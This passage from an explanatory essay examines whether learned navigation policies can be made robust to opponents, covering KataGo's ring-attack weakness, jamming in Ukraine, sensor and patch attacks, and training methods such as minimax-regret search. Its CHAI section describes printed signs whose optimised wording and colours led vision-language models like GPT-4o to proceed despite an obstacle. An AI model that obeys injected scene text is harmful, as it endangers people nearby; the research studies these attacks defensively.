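Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker exploited a different weakness. Training it took 2,223 chip-days, about 14 percent as many as training KataGo.

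The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 percent of 50 games.

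Human amateurs can beat this attacker, because it otherwise plays Go badly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running online. KataGo's developer, David Wu, and other Go players have independently confirmed the weakness.

### Each defence meets a new attack

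Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games have started from positions with such rings, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 chip-days against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The retrained attacker still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

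Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, the attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which analyses the board through small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They suspected that the old type might be judging a group's safety from local patterns and so misjudging large rings.

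They trained new attackers against every defended program, with these results.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
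| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. Developing the attack took only 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Wu added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost to an attack that used a larger ring.

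In each round of the nine-round defence, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the latest attacker, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Yet an attacker could still defeat it with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people hardly notice the differences between these rings and find all of them about equally easy to handle. The defenders had learned to deal with particular rings without learning what the rings have in common, even though the rules and the kind of weakness stayed the same throughout.

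The defences did make attacks more difficult. The separately trained attacker learned to beat the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but its training stalled at a 4 percent win rate when the defender searched 4,096. Wang and colleagues also found that attackers needed more computation for each gain in win rate against a defended KataGo than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more of this defensive training could make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

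Stopping a known attack also takes less computation than finding a new one. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders to resist them. But the defender needs a supply of new attacks to learn from, while an outside attacker needs to find only one that works. Training the last attacker in the series took 26 percent of the computation that had gone into the defender, and training the separate attacker took less than 5 percent.

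Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, and that training against many different opponents might work better than ordinary self-play. A robust Go program is possible in principle because perfect play exists, although the game is far too large for anyone to calculate it. The experiments show that three natural defences fail, which supports premise 5 but leaves open whether a future method could work.

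### How far Go resembles a road

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case. Go programs play far better than people, the opponent can make only legal moves, and resisting an opponent is the whole point of the game. A driving policy rarely meets opponents, and they have many more ways to interfere with it. If training fails in Go, it seems harder for it to succeed on a hostile road.

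In other ways, an attacker has an easier task in Go than on the road. He can place a stone exactly where he wants, see the whole board, and spend hundreds of moves leading the program into an unusual position. On a road, weather and traffic interfere with his plans, and other people may notice him repainting a kerb. A vehicle can also often stop, whereas a Go program must keep playing. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The ring weakness may come partly from training against opponents with the same blind spot, which would be less of a problem for a policy trained on recordings of many human drivers.

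The opportunity to practice is a more serious difference between Go and delivery vehicles. The ring attacker could play unlimited games against a program that couldn't adapt, but nobody could stage that many attacks on real delivery vehicles without being noticed. An opponent would need a copy of the policy, perhaps from a purchased or captured vehicle, and a simulator accurate enough that attacks developed in it also work on real vehicles. Getting a copy is plausible for a commercial product, but an accurate simulator of a vehicle's sensors and surroundings is much harder to get than a simulator of Go.

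The attacks carried over to programs that the attacker had never practised against, though less well. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and 2.5 percent against the vision transformer. These rates are low, but the attacker was predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network rather than their own. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, adapted it and beat Leela Zero even when it searched 100,000 positions per move. Keeping a policy secret would therefore make an opponent's work harder, but it wouldn't protect a vehicle whose policy shares a weakness with others that the opponent can study.

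Each attacker trained against fixed versions of KataGo, but Wu kept updating the program between attacks, much as a fleet's engineers would, so the objection that KataGo was frozen is only partly right. If engineers could correct the policy after every successful attack, their situation would be closer to the one with a live attacker in Montasser and colleagues' work, where the number of successful attacks can be limited. The updates to KataGo came months apart. A program that loses a game can play again the next minute, but a supply convoy may not have another vehicle to send while its engineers work on the correction.

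## The ways a navigating machine can be attacked in practice

The opponent in Montasser and colleagues' theorem may have any perturbation set. An opponent on a real road has to reach the vehicle through its satellite receiver, its cameras and laser scanners, its stored map, the ground and obstacles ahead, other road users, or any written or spoken instructions it follows. Engineers can list these channels in advance because they chose the equipment. Premise 4 depends on whether they can also list what someone might send through each channel, and on whether the list of channels stays the same.

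### Satellite signals and sensors

Satellite positioning signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a false position (spoofing). The attacker needs a transmitter within range, but no knowledge of the machine's policy.

Ukraine uses both against Russia's Shahed drones, which fly long distances to fixed targets. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relays an estimate for October and November 2024 by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group. In those months, electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt or deceive enemy equipment, was sending a growing share of the drones astray. The 45 percent is only a rough guide to how well the jamming worked, because the count relies on reported losses and mixes armed drones with cheap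 decoys.

In a more controlled example, described in the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained software to find and identify military vehicles in radar images. They then simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the software's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors of the same kind scattered at random had no effect, so the damage depended on where the attacker placed them. The attacker had to know where the vehicles were but not how the software worked.

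Researchers have attacked cameras and laser scanners too. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which patterns resembling dirt on the road misled lane-detection software, false laser returns made scanners detect objects that weren't there, and 3D-printed objects fooled the perception systems of driverless vehicles. These attacks change what the machine detects, which makes its planning go wrong.

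### Maps, obstacles and other road users

A stored map can become misleading without anyone tampering with the data. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington research institute's study based on dozens of interviews, describes long-range drones that locate themselves by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. An opponent could try to defeat this method by altering landmarks, and shelling may alter them anyway. A delivery vehicle that checks its position against a row of shopfronts has the same weakness, though an attacker would have to disguise enough of the street to outweigh the vehicle's other evidence of where it is.

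Attacking with obstacles takes even less expertise. The prankster with the traffic cone only has to guess that the vehicle will stop, and doesn't need access to its software. Parking a lorry across a narrow road is no evidence for premise 2, and neither is blowing up the only bridge, because both would stop any vehicle, whether software or a person is driving.

Other moving agents can react to what the machine does as well as block its way, as in the contests between simulated humanoids. On a road, a hostile driver could keep braking or swerving to learn how the vehicle responds. The driver would need repeated encounters with the same policy, which are fairly easy to arrange if a large commercial fleet uses it.

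### Signs that redirect a general model

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Engineers use it partly to get around premise 5, hoping that its general knowledge will help in situations that driving data doesn't cover. Burbano and colleagues showed that it also gives an opponent another way to attack, because a model that can read a sign may follow instructions on it.

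Burbano and colleagues tested signs against a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a driving system, a drone searching for a police car, and a small real robot car. The attacker could put a sign in view of the camera but couldn't touch or hack the machine. He knew its task and the model's standing instructions, and he could query the same model beforehand but had no access to its parameters. The researchers used an automated search to find wording and colours that worked across many pictures, then tested the signs on pictures the search had not used.

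The table gives the share of images for which each model produced the answer the attacker wanted. GPT-4o is a commercial model, and InternVL2.5 is a smaller model with published parameters.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone searching for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
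| Driving system | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the robot car tests, a second car blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop. GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the car and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. In a separate simulation of the whole landing, the drone chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but it went to the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

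An attack's success depended on both the sign's wording and its colours. In one driving scene, the same word failed in one set of colours and worked in another. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the best wording succeeded 25.5 percent of the time in plain black and white, and 72.8 percent when the search had also chosen the colours. Poor wording succeeded only about 6 percent of the time, however the sign looked.

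An ordinary network that turns camera images into steering angles can't follow written instructions. The ability to understand language was supposed to help with unfamiliar situations, but here it created the weakness. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to redirect than InternVL2.5 because it reads better. If so, improving a model's reading could make the problem worse, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers tested no defences, so the rates may be quite different for current systems.

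Teaching a model to ignore all text in a scene would cause other failures, since a driver has to obey a sign closing a bridge. The model has to judge whether whoever put up the sign had the authority to, and a forger will try to make that difficult.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists at least 39 attacks on machines of this kind and at least a dozen channels through which an attacker can reach them. One attack injects false signals into a robot's physical sensors, and its developers tested it both in simulation and on a real robot. Another slips instructions to software agents that navigate, and has so far been tested only in simulation. A machine has fairly few channels at any given time, but it gains more when engineers add equipment or abilities. The number of methods for attacking through each channel grows even if the engineers change nothing.

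### Which laboratory attacks would work outside

An opponent can't necessarily use every published attack. Zhang and colleagues contend that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are less of a risk than academic research implies. They say such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide things.

The main field test used a Jeep, a camera drone and printed patches, which are colourful patterns designed to cause errors in image-recognition software. The researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three detection models, the best case for an attack. When they added the patches digitally to the drone's footage, detection rates fell almost to zero. Printed patches on the real Jeep could still prevent the software from locating it correctly, but they stopped working once the drone was above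 about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

A real surveillance aircraft would be much further away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches would have to be at least the size of football fields, too large for anything that moves. Even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would let the software identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, enough to track it. That calculation treats frames as independent, but neighbouring frames look similar, so the correct identifications might come in bursts with long gaps between them.

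Lack of knowledge was less of an obstacle in a separate test on CIFAR-10 pictures, where Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that was 73 percent accurate. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker without its design or training data, who had to collect his own data and train a substitute model, still cut it to 18 percent. Keeping these details secret therefore gave this classifier little protection.

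Some of the difficulty of delivering an attack disappears in navigation. The Jeep's owner can't choose where the surveillance drone flies, but someone attacking a delivery vehicle can choose a bend in the road where it will pass within a few metres, and knows roughly where its cameras will be. An attack that works only occasionally can also do more harm, because surveillance software may be good enough if it is right once every few seconds, while a driving policy that is wrong for one second may run the vehicle off the road.

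The point about simpler methods is more convincing. Someone who wants to stop one delivery can fell a tree instead of calculating a pattern. Sophisticated attacks make more sense for avoiding notice, redirecting the vehicle instead of stopping it, or affecting a whole fleet with one method. CHAI's signs are cheap to print and worked on the robot car under varied lighting, so the general doubts about laboratory attacks apply less to them. People can read the signs, which is a disadvantage for the attacker, but Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English also worked.

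### What jamming did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest field record of opponents interfering with navigating machines. It is better evidence of how opponents behave than of what training can achieve, because most of these machines did not navigate by a learned policy. CNAS, another Washington research institute, found that people still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones, and CSIS reported that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. Jamming a piloted drone can cut its radio link to the pilot as well as its satellite positioning.

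CSIS describes two patterns of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or gun by disrupting drones within 200 to 300 metres, during their final approach. Larger systems cover much wider areas, and a belt of them about 60 kilometres deep runs along the border. Ukraine's own jammers also often interfere with Ukrainian drones. The drones still lose their signal, but these failures count as benign because nobody intends them.

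The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were intended for places with little jamming, such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Russian jamming in 2022 caused communication failures and reduced the drone's range. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a newer model that the company says resists jamming. People, not machine learning, built the assumption of little jamming into the X2, but training data recorded in the same places would have contained the same assumption.

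### Guidance in the final approach

One Ukrainian response to jamming was to let software fly the last part of the route. A pilot flies the drone until its camera can see the target, then marks the target on a screen, and onboard software steers from there. According to CSIS, target-recognition software works in combat at an average distance of about one kilometre. By the time the drone comes within range of a portable jammer that reaches 300 metres, it no longer needs the pilot's signal.

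People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that this raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. Success here means arriving within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, not hitting it exactly. These figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and some of the interviewees sell the technology. The software also helps with signal delays, hills that block radio, and unskilled pilots, so resistance to jamming can explain only part of the improvement. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without it.

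AI may protect a drone from attacks on its radio link, but it makes the drone depend more on its camera, which an enemy can deceive with decoys and camouflage. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who says that, in a certain sense, electronic warfare can't confuse a drone with AI. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage do confuse both software and human operators, and that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new battlefield data to keep up.

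Some limits on autonomy don't come from the enemy. Another expert quoted by UNN warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side. Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says her company uses image matching for final corrections but that a person should still make the final decision.

### Bombs, antennas and cables

Russia's glide bombs are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance. Ukraine tries to jam or spoof the guidance, in a contest that has developed over several years. Russia protects it with an antenna made of several elements, whose signals can be combined to reduce reception from the direction of a jammer. As a rule of thumb, n elements can cancel interference from at most n − 1 directions, so each side has a reason to keep adding equipment.

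According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), it became known in March 2024 that Russia had begun to replace four-element antennas with eight-element ones. In early 2025, Charter97's *Ukrainian Armed Forces Outsmarted Russian KABs* relayed a Ukrainian security expert's claim that a new jammer had made bombs miss within weeks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, also reported in *Russia’s Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise* that Russia needed many more bombs for the same results. Ukrainians found 12-element antennas in April 2025, and Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia now mass-produces a version with 16. Russia also has a new version of the bomb that glides more than 95 kilometres, twice as far as earlier models, according to *Ukraine Learned How to Jam Russian Bombs* in Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter.

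The Ukrainian news organisation Texty.org.ua tried to measure the effect by counting craters in satellite images. Since most targets are probably outside open fields, it compared the number of craters outside fields with what random bombing would produce. In one area in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, compared with about 218 expected by chance, a ratio of 1.3. In another area, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 between May and July 2026. Accuracy fell slightly during those months, which the researchers think may reflect Ukrainian adaptation.

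The two areas aren't directly comparable, because the higher figures partly depend on how much of the land is fields. Even if every bomb in the first area had landed outside the fields, its ratio would have been only 704 / 218, or about 3.2. The researchers also don't know what the bombs were aimed at. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* cites an independent analyst, Clement Molin, who found that about half of all glide bombs land in open terrain and that precision ranges from 10 to 90 percent between sectors. Accuracy probably recovered after the antenna upgrades, but it's uncertain by how much.

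The most effective answer to radio jamming has been the fibre-optic drone, which trails a cable thinner than fishing line back to its pilot and so has no radio link to jam. Engineers removed the channel instead of training the machine to cope with attacks through it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, Russia began using these drones on a large scale in August 2024, and by mid-2025 Ukraine was copying and adapting them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Trailing a cable isn't practical for a delivery vehicle in traffic, but the vehicle can do without some radio links.

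A new communication link can also open a channel for attack, because it gives the other side another signal to look for. LB.ua (2026) reports that some Shahed drones have carried mobile-phone modems since 2026, and ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian developers adding Starlink satellite terminals to drones.

Some attacks do not target the drone's sensors at all. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute paper, reports that Russia's Rubicon Centre hunts Ukrainian drone operators and jamming equipment. Preparing a drone for every kind of false signal would not protect its pilot. CNAS concludes that drones have given neither side a decisive advantage partly because of the fast cycle of innovation and copying.

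### The time between a new attack and an update

Zhang and colleagues say that once engineers detect an attack, updating a model against that specific example is often trivial. When they retrained their radar software on images with corner reflectors, its average precision rose from 32 to 56 percent, almost exactly where it had been before the attack. Most of the damage from a method like this comes between its first use and the next update.

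Suppose a fleet makes 200 deliveries a day. An opponent stages a new trick on a tenth of them, and the policy fails half the time, so the fleet loses ten deliveries a day. If the engineers take three weeks to respond, the trick costs 210 deliveries. If they take three days, it costs 30. When the opponent keeps inventing new tricks, the fleet's exposure depends on both sides' speed:

share of time exposed = days needed for an update / days between new methods

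up to a maximum of 1. An update time of 20 days and a new method every 60 days leave the fleet exposed a third of the time. If the opponent can find a new method every 20 days, the fleet is always exposed, even though its engineers eventually fix every weakness.

The formula assumes that each update works completely. Updates may not, since attackers in the Go experiments beat the updated programs with slightly different rings. A small variation on an old method can take far less time to find than a new method, which makes the denominator smaller.

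Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate how long each stage of a response to an attack takes: hours to distribute a software update, days to weeks to develop it, and weeks to train people. They say the time needed to notice an attack varies widely because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. New equipment takes even longer. Thirteen months passed between the first reports of eight-element antennas in Russian bombs and the discovery of 12-element ones.

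An opponent can make an attack harder to notice. Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker could show his message on a removable display and delete it afterwards. The engineers would then have a crashed vehicle and perhaps some camera footage, but no sign at the roadside. The attacker could also use a method so rarely that each failure looks like an accident. If he saves it for the one convoy that matters most to him, even an update issued the next morning comes too late.

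## Making hostile and unusual conditions in simulation

An opponent who saves a trick for the most important convoy does his damage before engineers can respond, so they would prefer to train the policy on the trick beforehand. They can't sabotage thousands of real deliveries for practice, but in a simulator they can create washed-out roads and false kerbs repeatedly, without waiting for these rare conditions to occur. Simulation is therefore the most serious challenge to the first half of premise 5, that no known way of enlarging the corpus closes the gap.

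### Covering twenty factors

Suppose a simulator for the delivery vehicle varies 20 factors, such as rainfall, load weight, sun height and jamming strength, and each has five settings. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Trying them all at a million simulated trips a second would take about three years.

Covering every pair of settings takes far less work. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, which makes 4,750 combinations. Each trip covers 190 of them, one for each pair. In mathematics, a list of trips that covers all 4,750 combinations is called a covering array of strength 2.

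For six factors, 25 trips are enough. Number the settings from 0 to 4, and let a and b each take every value from 0 to 4, which gives 25 trips. Then set the six factors to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Any two of these values determine a and b, so any two factors go through each of their 25 combinations exactly once. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, gives the general rule: when q is a prime number or a power of one, q² trips cover all pairs for q + 1 factors with q settings each.

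*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) describes a method that extends this to 20 factors. The factors go in a six-by-six grid, with 16 places left empty. The first 25 trips treat each column as a single factor, so everything in it gets the same setting. The next 25 do the same with the rows. Any two factors are in different columns or different rows, so at least one of the two sets of trips covers all combinations of their settings, and 50 trips are enough for every pair. The smallest possible number may be lower. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it is generally unknown except for pairs of two-setting factors.

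Covering larger groups of factors takes more trips. A group of t factors has 5ᵗ combinations of settings and each trip shows only one of them, so covering every group of three takes at least 125 trips and every group of six at least 15,625. A simulator can cover groups of six even with settings chosen at random, since about 316,000 random trips bring the expected number of missing combinations below one. For groups of 15, however, the minimum is over 30 billion trips.

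Testing small combinations of simulated conditions is enough only if failures usually depend on a few factors. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in a web server, a single value caused about 40 percent of failures, a pair of values caused another 30 percent, and three or fewer values caused almost 90 percent in total. Other programs showed a similar pattern, and no investigation had found a failure that required seven values. If driving policies fail in the same way, engineers can cover nearly all the dangerous combinations of the factors they have listed.

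Nobody planned those failures. Once engineers have fixed every failure that three settings can cause together, an opponent has a reason to look for failures that take eight. He may have trouble staging them, because he can't move the sun and would have to wait for the right load and weather. Combinations that are hard for engineers to cover are often hard for him to arrange too, unless he controls most of the factors.

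A covering array also includes each combination only at the chosen settings, and perhaps only once. The policy may fail at a rainfall level between two settings. One trip can reveal a failure, but a policy usually needs many trips to learn from it, so engineers have to decide how often each condition should appear in training.

### Varying the world at random

The simplest answer is domain randomisation, which draws the conditions for each simulated trip from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call it the standard technique for complex environments and credit a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues. Write θ for one simulated world, with all its settings, and V(π, θ) for the average reward that policy π earns there. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

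average of V(π, θ) over worlds θ drawn at random

The software draws a batch of worlds, trains the policy in them by reinforcement learning, and then draws a new batch. Engineers only have to choose the range of each factor and how often each value appears.

This objective weights each condition by how often it appears, as on real roads. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can therefore meet its training target while failing completely in a rare condition. Suppose the rewards for a trip add up to between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy's average is within ε of the best possible. If a condition appears in a share α of worlds, and α is no larger than ε, the policy can fail in all of those worlds and still meet the target, because it loses at most 1 in each, which lowers its average by at most α.

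The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as going to the cheese. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere else from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, then tested the mouse on mazes with the cheese in random places. With domain randomisation, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it was enough to put the cheese elsewhere in 1 percent of the training mazes.

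When the critical condition made up 1 percent of training, the mouse in the first task met it many times but still didn't learn to handle it. A covering array, in which each combination appears at least once, can therefore fall well short of what training needs. A delivery policy might similarly learn to turn left at every depot because the gate is nearly always on the left.

Random sampling also becomes less efficient as a simulator improves. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that a random draw is less likely to produce a world useful for learning when the space of possible worlds is larger. In his car-racing simulator, random tracks had few sharp turns. A failure that depends on ten particular settings of the delivery simulator would occur about once in 9.8 million random trips.

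### Training against a learned opponent

Instead of waiting for chance to produce a harmful condition, engineers can train a second policy to look for one. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed training a protagonist and an adversary together in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. If a stands for the adversary's choices, the protagonist tries to achieve

max over π of [ min over a of V(π, a) ]

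The navigator and the adversary usually train in turns, as the attackers and defenders did in Go. Engineers no longer have to specify how often each condition appears, but they still have to decide what the adversary may do.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tests an adversary that rearranges the surroundings before the task starts. The test environment was *Overcooked*, a simple video game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. The adversary could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a plate on an empty counter or some onions in an empty pot. None of these changes made the task impossible, and all of them could happen in normal play.

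The attacker had full access to the policy. It estimated how far each possible change would push the policy from its usual actions, skipped changes that often occurred in ordinary games, and combined the most harmful ones. This took much less computation than playing out every arrangement.

Training directly on the resulting kitchens may not work, because a policy that gets no reward there can't learn which actions are better. Wang and Liu therefore first trained the policy by imitation to act in the altered kitchens roughly as it had in the normal one. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal, randomly altered and deliberately altered kitchens. They call the method boosted adversarial training (BAT). The table shows their scores averaged over six kitchen layouts.

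| Training | Normal kitchen | Objects placed at random | Objects placed to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with extra practice | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, which protects against tiny changes to the input | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied kitchens from the start | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Novelty alone caused most of the ordinary policy's drop in score. A few randomly misplaced onions lowered its score by seven-eighths. When an adversary chose where to put the onions, the remaining score fell by more than half.

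BAT raised the score under attack about ninefold and also improved play in the normal kitchen, so robustness doesn't always reduce ordinary performance the way it did for the image classifiers. The extra training took up to 8 million steps on top of the original 10 million. Even then, three deliberately placed objects did more harm than three random ones, and the policy lost about 60 percent of its normal score.

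The attacker didn't need the exact policy either. Wang and Liu tried arrangements they had designed against other policies, trained separately by the same method. These did less damage than arrangements tailored to the policy but consistently more than random ones. An opponent with a similar vehicle could therefore prepare attacks in advance, although a flat kitchen with a few kinds of object is far simpler than a road.

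### Searching for regret

A learned opponent who only wants the policy to score badly has an easy way to succeed. He can demolish the only bridge in every simulated world, and the policy then learns nothing, because no action would have helped. Researchers avoid this by rewarding the opponent for regret, the difference between the best score any policy could achieve in a world and the score this policy achieves:

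regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here are three simulated deliveries with invented scores.

| World | Best possible score | This policy's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bridge destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False kerb on a narrow lane | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Steep hill after rain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An opponent who minimises the score chooses the bridge. One who maximises regret chooses the false kerb, where the policy has most to learn. The policy's aim is then minimax regret, which means making its largest regret in any world as small as possible:

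min over π of [ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ]

If the agent can observe everything that matters about a world, some policy acts optimally in every world, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy trained to within ε of that minimum scores within ε of the best possible in every world in the space, no matter which worlds an opponent picks or how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that such a policy can't make the mouse's mistake.

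The guarantee weakens when the policy can't see everything. A driver who can't tell whether a road is in Britain or France will have regret in one of the two countries, whichever side he chooses. The worst-case regret then can't fall below a certain level, and training doesn't reward the policy for reducing regret in easier worlds below that level.

### Finding the worlds with the most regret

The best possible score is unknown in most worlds, so practical methods must estimate it. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses three learners. A generator designs a world, and two policies, the protagonist and the antagonist, both attempt it. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. The generator gets no reward for a world that is impossible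 for both policies.

PAIRED can go wrong when the protagonist and antagonist policies differ by accident. In Jiang's car-racing tests, the generator often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on them did little to prepare the protagonist for difficult tracks.

Two later methods need no antagonist. Robust prioritised level replay draws random worlds, estimates the policy's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The policy trains only on stored worlds, and the software updates the estimates as the policy improves. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored worlds and keeps the altered versions with high estimated regret. It can turn an easy maze into a hard one by adding one wall at a time.

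Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with domain randomisation. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese when only 1 percent of the underlying mazes had it elsewhere, while domain randomisation needed 10 percent. The regret-based methods did this by picking out the rare mazes and replaying them. The best version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible score, succeeded at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

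The other versions still failed when the cheese was in certain places, which an average score would not show. For one maze, the researchers moved the cheese to 122 positions and recorded where the mouse succeeded. Mice trained with the weaker methods found it in some positions but not others, and there were fewer failures as the methods improved or the rare mazes became more common.

Some gaps arose because the search couldn't reach the right mazes. Replay can't store a maze that the generator has never produced. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so they couldn't create the missing cheese positions either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the mistake even if the original mazes always had the cheese in the corner.

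Poor estimates of regret caused other failures. Except in the version that calculated regret exactly, the software treated the policy's highest score so far in a world as the best possible score. If the policy had never done well there, regret looked low and the software moved on to other worlds. In a harder task with keys and chests, the policy rarely got high scores by luck, and ACCEL with these estimates did worse than domain randomisation. A simulator for the delivery vehicle could have the same problem with a trick that the policy has never overcome, since the software can't easily distinguish a hard road from an impossible one.

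### Learning from copies of the policy

Other road users are harder to simulate than walls, because they react. Self-play fills the simulated world with copies of the policy itself. Each copy tries to maximise its own reward while all the others use the same policy:

max over π of V(π, when everyone else also uses the current policy)

In a driving simulator, each copy of the policy could have its own starting point and destination. Early in training, the copies would block junctions and cut each other off. As the policy learned to merge, the cars around it would too, so the task would keep changing without anyone writing new scenarios. This method mostly requires computation and needs no recordings of human drivers.

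Self-play trains a policy against copies of itself, but strangers may not behave like any of those copies. A copy rewarded for reaching its destination gains no reward from causing a crash, so self-play with that reward produces plenty of clumsy drivers but few malicious ones. Even when every copy is rewarded for beating the others, as in Go, the copies can share a weakness that an outsider later finds.

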